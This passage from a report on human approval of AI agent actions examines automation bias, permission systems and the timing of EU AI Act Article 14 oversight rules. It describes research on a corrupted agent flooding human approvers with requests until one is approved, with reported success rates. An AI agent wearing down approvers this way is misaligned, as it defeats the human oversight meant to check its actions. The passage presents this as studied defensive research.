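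People may not make this adjustment. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, although the permission systems also differed in other ways.

A corrupted agent may send many requests so that one gets through. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway limits the rate, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver, so the limits reduce the number of prompts but don't make each remaining decision reliable.

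### The EU's requirement on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

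Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against a summary that leaves something out, since teaching Skitka's students about such errors did not reduce their omissions. Article 14 also mentions suitable interface tools, which could include a trusted card, but it does not require a particular display or set a maximum unsafe approval rate. It covers only systems the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, so it would not normally apply to an agent that cleans up a shared drive.

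Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.
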